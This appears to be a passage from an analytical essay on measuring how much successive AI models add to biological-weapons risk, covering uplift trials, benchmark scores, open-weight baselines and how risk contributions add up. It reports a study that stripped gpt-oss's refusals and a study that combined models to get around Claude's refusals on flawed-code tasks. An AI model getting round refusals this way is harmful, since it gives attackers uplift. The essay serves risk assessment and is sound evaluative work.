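Laboratory trials come closer to what an attacker would have to do, and their results so far are much weaker. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic concluded that it could not tell from the pilot how much AI helps, but that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many people think. In another small trial, published in December 2025, ten novices tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Those with a language model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

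In a later and far larger trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble a workflow in viral genetics, from handling small volumes of liquid to growing cells. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Across the tasks, people with the models were an estimated 1.42 times as successful, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from about a quarter less success to more than two and a half times as much.

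Even the top of that interval is below 2.8, the ratio up to which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. Anthropic originally derived that threshold for a "real-world" trial and applied it to written plans as a precaution, so a laboratory result is a more natural comparison. However, the 1.42 describes success at individual tasks, and an attacker would have to succeed at several in a row. If the gains were independent, three such tasks would give a ratio of 1.42³ ≈ 2.9, which is above the threshold.

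Novices gained much more from models of the same generation when they worked on a computer than in the laboratory. In a trial published in early 2026, they answered eight sets of biology questions and problems, with up to 13 hours for some of the tasks. Those with several models, again including o3 and Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks differed from those in the laboratory, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 is not exact, but it is large.

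There are several likely reasons why models help novices more on written tasks than in the laboratory. A language model produces written answers, so a novice who copies one out gets most of the benefit. In the laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the steps, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Marking also matters, because a plan with nine good steps and one bad one earns most of the points, even though the bad step may cause the experiment to produce nothing.

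Novices also struggle to catch a model's mistakes. In exercises with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The errors included quantities that turned out to be guesses. This suggests that people with some laboratory experience might gain more from a model in laboratory work than novices do. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of such people, although they are arguably the more worrying group because they have less to learn.

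RAND's Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think that safety assessments overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and argue that models can put into words much of what such a project requires. Their evidence, one historical case and conversations with three models from 2024, shows that the models could give accurate instructions, but not how many people could follow them. The results from the 153 novices are better evidence on that question, at least for inexperienced people and the models of mid-2025.

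For now, it seems reasonable to treat results on paper as a high estimate of how much a model helps a novice, and laboratory results as a lower, more realistic one. Citing only the 2.53 or only the 1.42 is misleading.

### Keeping a control group without AI

All these trials need a control group that works roughly as people did before chatbots, and such a group is becoming hard to find.

AI-written answers in search engines are the most obvious problem. They help a control group that uses an ordinary search page, which raises its score and lowers the ratio of the model group's score to the control group's. Suppose that people with a model score 63%, and that the control group scores 25% without AI answers but would score 35% with them. The ratio would drop from 2.5 to 1.8 even though the model was just as helpful. Amazon gave its control group what Gupta and colleagues call a "traditional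 search engine". In a careful trial, the organisers also specify the search settings, block chatbots and AI answers, and log what people visit, so that they can check afterwards whether the control group worked without AI. If they have the resources for a third group, they can let it search in the ordinary way. The difference between the two control groups then shows how much AI already contributes to everyday research.

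What participants have already learned from AI is harder to deal with. A student who spent two years asking a chatbot about biology still has that knowledge if the organisers take the chatbot away, so the control group does better than a similar group would have done in 2021. The bias can also go the other way, because someone who has never done research without a chatbot may be worse at working without one than a novice was in 2021.

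In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops against an engineered disease. Anthropic reports that seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task impossible without the model. They may have been right, but people who use a tool every day are not good judges of how they would manage without it. The exercise could not test their opinion because every team had the model.

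Amazon asked everyone who registered about their experience with language models and tried to balance experience levels across its three groups. This keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but it can't show how people would perform if AI had never existed, because all the groups have lived with it. To learn how much that matters, organisers could report results separately for people with little and much experience of AI, although these people probably differ in other ways too.

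Organisers can also keep the plans that control groups wrote without AI in 2024 or 2025. Graders can then mark those plans again alongside new ones, in random order and without knowing which is which. A revised marking scheme would affect old and new plans alike, which would have removed the doubt about Sonnet 3.7. This works only if later participants get the same task, the same time and similar tools. The old plans will become more valuable every year, since nobody will be able to recruit such a control group again.

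Finally, trials take so long that the models in them go out of date. The trial with 153 novices tested models of mid-2025, and its results appeared in early 2026, when Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the uplift of a new model from its scores on standard tests:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here each B is a score on one test, and each β is that test's weight, estimated from past trials. Developers would then need new trials only as spot checks, or when the formula predicts a dangerous value. But very few trials are available for estimating the weights, and a higher test score does not always mean greater uplift. In Anthropic's results from May 2025, Sonnet 4 scored lower than Sonnet 3.7 on the Virology Capabilities Test but had a higher ratio in the planning trial.

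Organisers can shorten the delay by recruiting participants and settling the marking scheme before a model is ready. During a long trial, they can also add a group with the newest model, provided they add some new participants to the control group at the same time.

If people with the models of 2025 did two and a half times as well as people without, this remains a fair lower estimate for as long as attackers can get models that are at least as helpful. A small or null result may not hold for later models, because they may help more. The laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 applies to novices using the models of mid-2025 and sets no upper limit on what novices could do with those of late 2026.

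## Comparing a new model with its predecessors and with open-weight models

An uplift trial can take months, and some developers release a new model every few weeks, so for most releases evaluators use a faster method that doesn't require recruiting a control group. They give the old and new models the same tests, ask specialists who have worked with both which was more useful, and report the difference.

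Anthropic organises its reporting around this method. It publishes a risk report on all its models from time to time, most recently in February and August 2026. It then explains in each new model's system card how that model changes the conclusions of the latest report.

Anthropic says its safety policy requires a public analysis only when a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Models released without an analysis do not change the reference point, so several small improvements can add up to a difference large enough to trigger the requirement. But each analysis Anthropic publishes voluntarily, even of a slightly better model, raises the reference point for the next model.

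Expert reviews can measure both cumulative and marginal contributions with little extra work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts score the model's help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. This score roughly compares the model with a world without AI. For the marginal comparison, the biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model equal to or lower than its predecessor.

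### Eighteen months of Claude releases

The table covers Anthropic's main releases from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last row draws on *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the system card.

| Date | Model | Compared mainly with | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
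| May 2025 | Opus 4 | People with only the internet, and fixed thresholds | Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of help and applied ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Earlier Opus models | Anthropic kept ASL-3 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, not only in biology |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic found significant gains and placed the model near the CB-2 threshold |
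| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Stronger Opus and Mythos models | Anthropic saw no advance on those models and called the uplift limited |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Anthropic judged it no more capable overall |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | Anthropic found modest gains and kept the same biological safeguards |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic found only modest differences |
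| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Mowshowitz saw a modest improvement and agreed that the model stayed below CB-2 |

Two of these steps were large, and Anthropic reported them as large. Most of the others were small. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 this was almost inevitable, because Anthropic compared them with stronger models it had already assessed.

The change from the first row to the last is much larger than most individual rows suggest. In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Claude could significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon. By June 2026, it was asking whether Claude could replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new one. Anthropic hesitantly concluded that Mythos 5 could not, and rated the resulting risk as low but higher than for any previous model. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 then added modest gains.

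The cards contain much less about known weapons. Anthropic called its analysis of that risk for Mythos 5 very similar to the one in its February report. It also says it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. Because the planning trials described earlier also stop at Opus 4, nobody can say how much more help a novice could get from Mythos 5.2.

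Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, and he wants to know what result would have triggered the next threshold. He thinks this increment is unlikely to have been the dangerous one, but doubts that the method would catch a dangerous one in advance. He quotes graders who estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. That increase of almost 80% looks larger than "modest". Such estimates are guesses, but they quantify the total help a model gives as well as the increase over its predecessor.

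### Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test

The cumulative contribution of AI models is easier to track if the test stays the same. The best candidate is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks dangerous abilities, uses the VCT because the major developers also use it. The test has 322 questions, many with images. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post announcing the test. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

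| Date | Model | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic, with a revised version of the test |
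| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% | SecureBio |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 3 points more than its predecessor, 17 more than o3 and 39 more than the human experts. A novice without AI would presumably score lower than the experts, so the model's lead over novices is probably larger. These differences don't measure risk directly, and SecureBio calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk.

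Scores from different testers are not always consistent. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a page that collects published results, lists xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking at 61.0%, but GPT-5.5's 52.0% in April 2026 was the highest score of any leading model SecureBio had tested. The two figures probably come from different test set-ups. SecureBio's scores for OpenAI's models are easier to compare with one another. They rose by about 8 percentage points in the year after o3 and by another 9 in the following seven months.

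Even one company's scores can shift when it changes the test. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. But they are as large as the differences between successive models, so a gap of two or three points between releases may not reflect a real difference between the models.

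### Why later improvements can look like zero

Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks, although they had mostly scored below human experts in early 2023. The VCT was an exception at the time.

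Suppose that each new model triples the odds of a correct answer. If the first model gets 50%, its successors get 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8%. The improvement in odds is the same each time, but the reported gains are 25 points, then 15, then about 6, then about 2. If the test has a margin of error of 3 points, the last model will look no better than the one before, even though it makes only a third as many mistakes. Reporting the share of wrong answers helps for a while, but eventually most of the remaining wrong answers will be to faulty or ambiguous questions, and evaluators will need a harder test.

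A pass mark stops being informative long before scores reach the test's maximum. Anthropic considers a VCT result notable if it reaches the expert baseline of 22.1%, and every model in the table easily exceeded that. The threshold therefore doesn't distinguish between these models, though the test can still show improvement above 58%.

The score may also stay flat because the model improved in other areas. Mythos 5 scored a point lower than Mythos Preview on the VCT, but Anthropic found significant gains across its chemical and biological tests as a whole, and experts called it the strongest model they had evaluated. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 77% and the older Opus 4.7 scored 82%. Anthropic attributed this to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which skipped small steps that earned points under the marking scheme.

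Refusals also make models hard to compare. On another of its tests, which covers work with particular human pathogens, SecureBio found that Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes a capable model look weak, while leaving them out means scoring each model on different questions. The best comparison uses versions of both models that do not refuse, but outside evaluators can rarely get these for closed models.

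For these reasons, "no significant difference from the previous model" is weak evidence that nothing changed. Epoch AI similarly argues that poor results on these benchmarks are good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, but that good results are ambiguous because the tests leave out much of the real work.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated the worst that someone could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made a version as capable in biology as they could, removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and tested it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

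OpenAI compared the worst-case version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its closed model o3. Both gpt-oss and o3 were tested without refusals. On OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but its lead was often small. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on practical know-how and slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was clearly ahead of all three on a new troubleshooting test. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek with web access.

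Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

In one respect, the study probably overstated the difference between gpt-oss and the rival models, because OpenAI did not try to elicit the rival models' most dangerous capabilities. But a determined attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, since OpenAI used limited training data and simple tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that some results had margins of several percentage points. They also left out practical differences, such as how easy each model is to run.

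Timing affected the result too. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so OpenAI could include them only in its own tests. A study completed a few weeks earlier would have had a weaker set of open models to compare with. A developer can therefore reduce the marginal risk of an open release by waiting, without changing the model.

The same results look different against a baseline without AI. Worst-case gpt-oss scored above human experts on long written questions about biological threats, where OpenAI puts experts at about 20%, but below them at debugging protocols. Its average on SecureBio's tests was close to that of o3, which had beaten 94% of virologists on the VCT. Novices in the trials described earlier used o3 among other models, with large gains on computer-based tasks and less certain gains in the laboratory. So gpt-oss probably made some help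 of this kind permanently available, but the statement that it "does not substantially advance the frontier" doesn't indicate how much.

In addition to the marginal comparison, OpenAI checked gpt-oss against a fixed baseline. It reasoned that o3 was below its "High" level, which it measures against the tools of 2021, and that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3. However, a model below "High" can still help someone cause biological harm.

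### Why the open-weight baseline only rises

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast gpt-oss with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, whose larger version had more than 3 million downloads a month.

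This makes the post-AI baseline a ratchet. If *c* is the biological ability of a new open model and *B* is that of the best open model so far, then

new baseline = max(*B*, *c*).

Only a strong release raises the baseline, and no release can lower it. The next developer will compare its model with gpt-oss instead of DeepSeek R1-0528, so it can add another 4 points and report the same small difference. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to "High" or beyond without any clear jump, so they want developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

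The new baseline applies to closed models as well. But equal test scores do not mean equal risk, because the same ability may do more harm in an open model than behind a company's website. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, represent this with a multiplier:

harm under a given form of release = *s* × harm with public access through the developer's servers.

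Here *s* is 1 for ordinary public access, less than 1 if only vetted users get in, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can copy and modify. They found too little evidence to give a defensible value of *s* for biology. But if *s* is 2 for an open model, releasing one with the same score as a public closed model would double the harm that the closed model alone adds.

### How far behind open models are

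In March 2026, Casper and colleagues cited estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The gpt-oss study suggests that the gap in biology was sometimes shorter. DeepSeek R1-0528 came out about six weeks after o3. On SecureBio's tests, it scored only 3 to 5 points below worst-case gpt-oss, which was about level with o3.

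If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, the best open models of December 2026 are about as capable as the closed models of December 2025 to June 2026. They would score between Opus 4.5's 48% and Mythos Preview's 57% on the VCT.

This guess is difficult to check. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of no biological risk evaluations published by DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Public biological results for the 2026 Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen models are still scarce. A developer that uses "the best open-weight model" as its baseline may therefore have to measure that model itself. It should publish the result, because every other developer making the same comparison needs it too.

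### Lead time

A closed model that is ahead of all open ones can add to the risk only during its *lead time*, the period before an open model catches up. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) stated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". When the model's safeguards detect a request whose answer could serve either research or weapons development, they pass it to the less capable Opus 5. If the safeguards work, Fable 5 gives the public little more help with such requests than Opus 5 already did.

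Opus 5 and Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5) score within 4 points of each other on the VCT, so the test barely measures the ability that Anthropic is trying to hold back. The difference between the models must lie mostly in harder work that the VCT does not cover. If open models lag by 6 to 12 months, one would match Mythos 5 between December 2026 and June 2027. After that, the marginal contribution of Mythos 5 would be close to zero, but the risk would not have fallen, because people could get the same help from a model without working safeguards.

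A release can also shorten its own lead time. Rivals can train their models on the new model's answers, learn what is possible, and use its success to raise money. Suppose a closed model with safeguards adds risk at a rate of 2 in a million per year until an open model matches it after nine months. The open model then adds 10 in a million per year, and the closed one adds no further risk. Now suppose the closed release helps the open developers finish three months sooner. The table gives the risk added over the first year.

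| Chances in a million | From the closed model | From the open model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model not released | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Released, no effect on rivals | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Released, rivals three months faster | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

A comparison on release day would show that the closed model adds 1.5 in a million. Its full effect is 6.0 − 2.5 = 3.5 in a million, most of which comes from a model that another developer released later. Better safeguards on the closed model would reduce its direct effect but might do little about the effect that comes through the later model.

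The three-month figure is invented, and it is very hard to tell how much a particular release speeds up rival developers, because some of them would have had the same ideas anyway. A developer could at least give a range and state whether its conclusion would still hold at the high end of that range.

Lead time also gives other people a chance to prepare. If open-weight models stay 6 to 12 months behind, Mythos 5.2's results on biological tests are a rough forecast of the biological capabilities of models that anyone will be able to download between May and November 2027.

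## Adding up the contributions of many models

Marginal reasoning does not have to undercount. If someone measures the risk after every release and keeps the results, the marginal risks add up exactly to the cumulative contribution. Write R₀ for the risk without modern AI models and R₁, R₂, … Rₙ for the risk after each successive release, with everything else held fixed. Then

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀.

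The intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the invented example, AI raised the risk from 120 to 152 in a million. Suppose this happened over four releases, which took the risk to 135, 146, 150 and then 152. The steps are 15, 11, 4 and 2, which add up to the total increase of 32.

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to work out how much of a disease several risk factors cause. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, hypothetically remove the risk factors one at a time and calculate how much the number of cases falls at each step. They point out that, by definition, the order affects the size of the individual steps but not their sum. An analyst could likewise remove the newest or the oldest AI model first and get a total of 32 either way.

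However, old measurements do not always add up to today's total, because the world changes between releases. In the earlier table, the same AI added 16 in a million under 2021 conditions and 32 under 2026 conditions. Suppose developers released half of it under the old conditions and correctly reported an increase of 8, then released the other half in 2026 and correctly reported 16. Their reports add up to 24 instead of 32, because none of them includes the extra 8 that the older models added once materials got cheaper.

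Users who retrain an open-weight model can also raise the risk between releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that developers cannot observe how people use published weights, so the model's developer may never find out. To get a correct total, an analyst therefore has to re-estimate the older steps under current conditions or measure the whole difference from scratch.

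### Rounding small steps to zero

Suppose that 20% of people succeed at some task without AI, and that each of ten successive models raises the success rate by 10% of its previous value. The first model raises it to 22%, and the tenth to 0.2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 52%. If each developer compares its model only with the previous one and reports "no significant difference", none of the ten reports will show the overall increase.

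Such reports are likely because small differences are extremely expensive to detect. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups. With the usual settings it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

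| Comparison | Success rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| First model with no AI | 22% and 20% | about 6,500 |
| Tenth model with the ninth | 51.9% and 47.2% | about 1,760 |
| Tenth model with no AI | 51.9% and 20% | 32 |

A trial with 75 people in each group, about the size of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, would have a 6% chance of detecting the first step, barely above its false-alarm rate. It would have a 99% chance of detecting the total. If developers ran ten such trials, one per release and each with new participants, there would be about an even chance that none of them would produce a significant result.

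A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small, so Gan advises researchers to calculate statistical power beforehand. Calculating it afterwards adds almost no information beyond the p-value. A developer should therefore state in advance the smallest increase its trial could reliably detect.

Recording the estimates instead of zeros helps, but the sum is still imprecise because the random errors of all ten trials build up in it. The intermediate values cancel in the identity because each is the same number both times it appears, but two trials with different participants produce two different estimates of it. The ten trials would use 1,500 people and give an estimated total of 32 points, with a margin of about 47 points either way. A single trial comparing the tenth model with no AI would use 150 people and have a margin of about 14 points. Someone who wants to know the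 total should therefore measure it directly from time to time.

Medical researchers know this problem as *biocreep*. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug passes if it is not worse than the standard drug by more than an agreed margin. A slightly worse drug can pass and become the standard against which the next drug is tested, and that drug can be slightly worse again. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) simulated 174 such trials 10,000 times each, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering the trials were worse than the standard. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and when they assumed that only half the treatments were worse, the average chance was 36%.

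*A victim of its own progress* (2026), a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo trials, not just on the latest comparison between two drugs. The counterpart for AI is a control group without AI, or the plans such a group wrote when researchers could still recruit one.

### Models that can replace one another

Imagine five equally capable models, any one of which gives an attacker all the help that the five can give together. Without them the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.3%, and with one or more of them it is 0.6%. If we count each model's contribution in order of release, the first adds 0.3 percentage points and the other four add nothing. The sum is 0.3 points, which equals the total increase in risk.

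Suppose each of the five developers asks how the risk would change if its own model disappeared today. Each can truthfully answer that the risk would stay the same. The five contributions estimated this way sum to zero, although together the models have doubled the risk.

Developers can miss the total increase in risk without any dishonesty. If all five release in the same month, and each includes the other four models in its baseline, nobody measures the increase from 0.3% to 0.6%. The increase can also drop out of the record later, if the developer of the first model retires it and an analyst deletes its entry, which accounts for the whole 0.3 points, even though the risk hasn't fallen. The analyst has to reassign that entry to the models that now sustain the risk.

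The opposite error is to compare every model with a world without AI and add the results. Each of the five then counts for 0.3 points, and the sum is 1.5 points, five times the true figure. Adding up the planning-trial results for successive Claude models would be the same error, because each result already includes most of the help that the earlier models gave.

Adding percentages can also give the wrong total. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that never affect the same person. Calculated separately, one accounts for 16.7% of cancers and the other for 37.5%, which adds up to 54.2%, but together they account for only about 44%. The two percentages are shares of different totals, because each calculation leaves out the cancers due to the other exposure. The numbers of extra cases can be added directly. An account of AI models should likewise add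 chances in a million and work out percentages only at the end.

### Models that do more together

Some models make each other more useful. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested models on 300 tasks that required working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the more capable model, never succeeded because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, succeeded about 3% of the time. Using the two models together raised the success rate to 43%.

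Tested alone, Claude 3 Opus would appear to add nothing, but it adds 40 percentage points to the success rate when people already have the weaker model. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to test combinations of models, and to repeat the tests after release, because each new model may change what people can do with the old ones. The gain varied a lot. With Mixtral, another open model, success rose only from 25% to 31%. A language model graded the answers. None of the tasks involved biology, so the experiment did not measure how large the effect would be in that field.

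The table compares three ways of adding up the models' contributions, all in percentage points. For the coding tasks, an attacker without any model is assumed to always fail.

| | Sum when each model is compared with no AI | Sum in order of release | Sum when each model is removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five interchangeable models (yearly risk) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B (success rate) | 3 | 43 | 83 |

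Only adding up what each model contributes beyond those released before it gives the true total, both when models replace one another and when they work together. Comparing each model with no AI overcounts in the first case and undercounts in the second. Removing each model while keeping all the others does the reverse.

Health statistics provide a real example of overcounting by removal. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites a worldwide study that attributed 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, and smaller shares to high body weight, a lack of fruit and chewing tobacco. The five shares add up to 115.8% because the sum counts cancers that need two causes, such as smoking and drinking, once for each cause. The earlier example of AI and cheaper biotechnology counted some cases twice in the same way.

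Lee and Wu give each combination of causes its own share. They attribute 41.9% of the deaths to single risk factors, about 33% to combinations and 25.4% to everything else. They assume that the risk factors occur independently and multiply each other's effects, and they admit that such assumptions are difficult to check.

### Dividing the total among developers

Even with a correct total, people may disagree about how much of it each developer should answer for. The order of release assigns the whole 0.3 points to whichever of the five interchangeable models came first, perhaps by a week. The *Shapley value*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, removes this accident of timing. It is the average amount that a model adds over all the orders in which the models could have arrived:

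share of model *m* = average over all orders of [R(earlier models and *m*) − R(earlier models)]

Each of the five models comes first in a fifth of the orders. It adds 0.3 points in those and nothing in the others, so its share is 0.06 points. In the coding experiment, Claude 3 Opus adds nothing if it comes first and 40 points if it comes second, so its share is 20 points. Llama 2 70B adds 3 points if it comes first and 43 if it comes second, so its share is 23. The shares always add up to the total because the amounts the models add do so in every order.

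Ferguson and colleagues call this calculation the average attributable fraction and use it to attribute a share of strokes to each of ten risk factors. Ten factors can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, so they sample orders at random and recommend using at least 1,000. A computer can easily do the same for AI models, but the inputs are much harder to find. Ten models form 1,024 possible sets, including the empty set, and each needs its own risk estimate. Epidemiologists can compare patients who have different combinations of risk factors, but we can observe only one world with AI, and most of the 1,024 sets have never existed on their own.

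The analyst also has to decide how removing one model would affect the others. Ferguson and colleagues stress that risk factors affect each other, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. Similarly, if developers trained a later model on an earlier one's answers, the later model might have been weaker without the earlier one.

The result depends on what counts as one contributor. Suppose one company made four of the five interchangeable models and a rival made the fifth. If the contributors are models, the company's share is 0.24 points and the rival's is 0.06. If the contributors are companies, each has a share of 0.15. Mathematics gives no reason to prefer either choice. If someone releases a sixth equivalent model, every model's share falls to 0.05 points, although the world is no safer. The shares cannot be used to judge whether the total is acceptable or to predict what would happen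 if a developer withdrew its model.

For that last purpose, it is better to leave the joint effects undivided. Lee and Wu do this for oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan, attributing 19.7% to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, and 27.1% to the two together. If people stopped chewing, the deaths would fall by 18.5% + 27.1% = 45.6%. Someone deciding whether to run a campaign against betel quid needs that total, which a table of Shapley values would not contain.

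Courts sometimes have to divide blame without knowing which company harmed which victim. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) describes a Michigan case over DES, a synthetic hormone that had injured people, in which the court made each manufacturer pay according to its share of the market. Dividing blame by market share would work badly for AI and biological weapons, because almost all users are harmless and the few attackers might prefer a model that hardly anyone else uses.

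### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher David Krueger, who made the comparison with a careless laboratory discussed earlier, also has a more practical objection. He argues that a developer can make its marginal risk as small as it likes by moving at the same pace in smaller steps, and that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. If that 10% increase compounded every month, the risk would more than triple in a year.

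Krueger's objection holds for any rule that judges each step alone, as the earlier example of twelve small releases showed. It applies much less to measuring the steps, because splitting a release does not change the sum, and anyone who keeps a record of the steps can still add them up. Krueger himself mentions limiting the rate of increase instead, though he had not seen anybody propose this. His figure of 10% also assumes that every company adds something new. If ten companies only matched each other, together they would raise the risk by 1%.

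Equal relative improvements can also add more risk each time. In the example with ten releases, each model's success rate was a tenth higher than the previous model's, but the first improvement added 2 percentage points and the tenth added 4.7. A developer could report "another 10%" every time while the absolute increase in danger kept growing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns about this kind of exponential growth. The growth can last long enough to matter, although it cannot continue forever, since the seventeenth such step would take the success rate past 100%.

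Krueger's third argument is that there are only three to ten leading developers, so the marginal risk from one of them should be no less than a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is intolerable, he thinks, a tenth of it probably is too. A commenter answered with a calculation about AI that escapes human control, a different danger with the same arithmetic. Suppose that each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and that whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of having failed to make it safe. The risk of extinction is then

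(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%.

With two developers it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%. The first developer adds 72 percentage points, the second adds 14.4, and the third adds only 2.88, far less than a third of the total.

Krueger conceded that his estimate had been too simple, and replied that it is more accurate for smaller risks and can also fail when the risks of different projects are correlated. Both points are correct. If three developers each run an independent 1% risk, the total is 2.97%, and the third adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third. But when risks are correlated, the estimate can fail even if the total is small. The five interchangeable models together add only 0.3 points, and the fifth adds nothing, because all five would help the same attackers in the same way. Misuse of AI in biology is probably closer to this case than to the three independent developers, so dividing the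 total by the number of developers is a poor guide to what one more model adds.

The two men also calculated different quantities. Each developer's Shapley value is 29.76 points, a third of 89.28, while removing one developer and leaving the other two lowers the risk by 2.88 points. The commenter agreed with Krueger that his own calculation ignores that developers could coordinate. If all three stopped, the risk would fall by the full 89.28 points.

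### When no single release makes a difference

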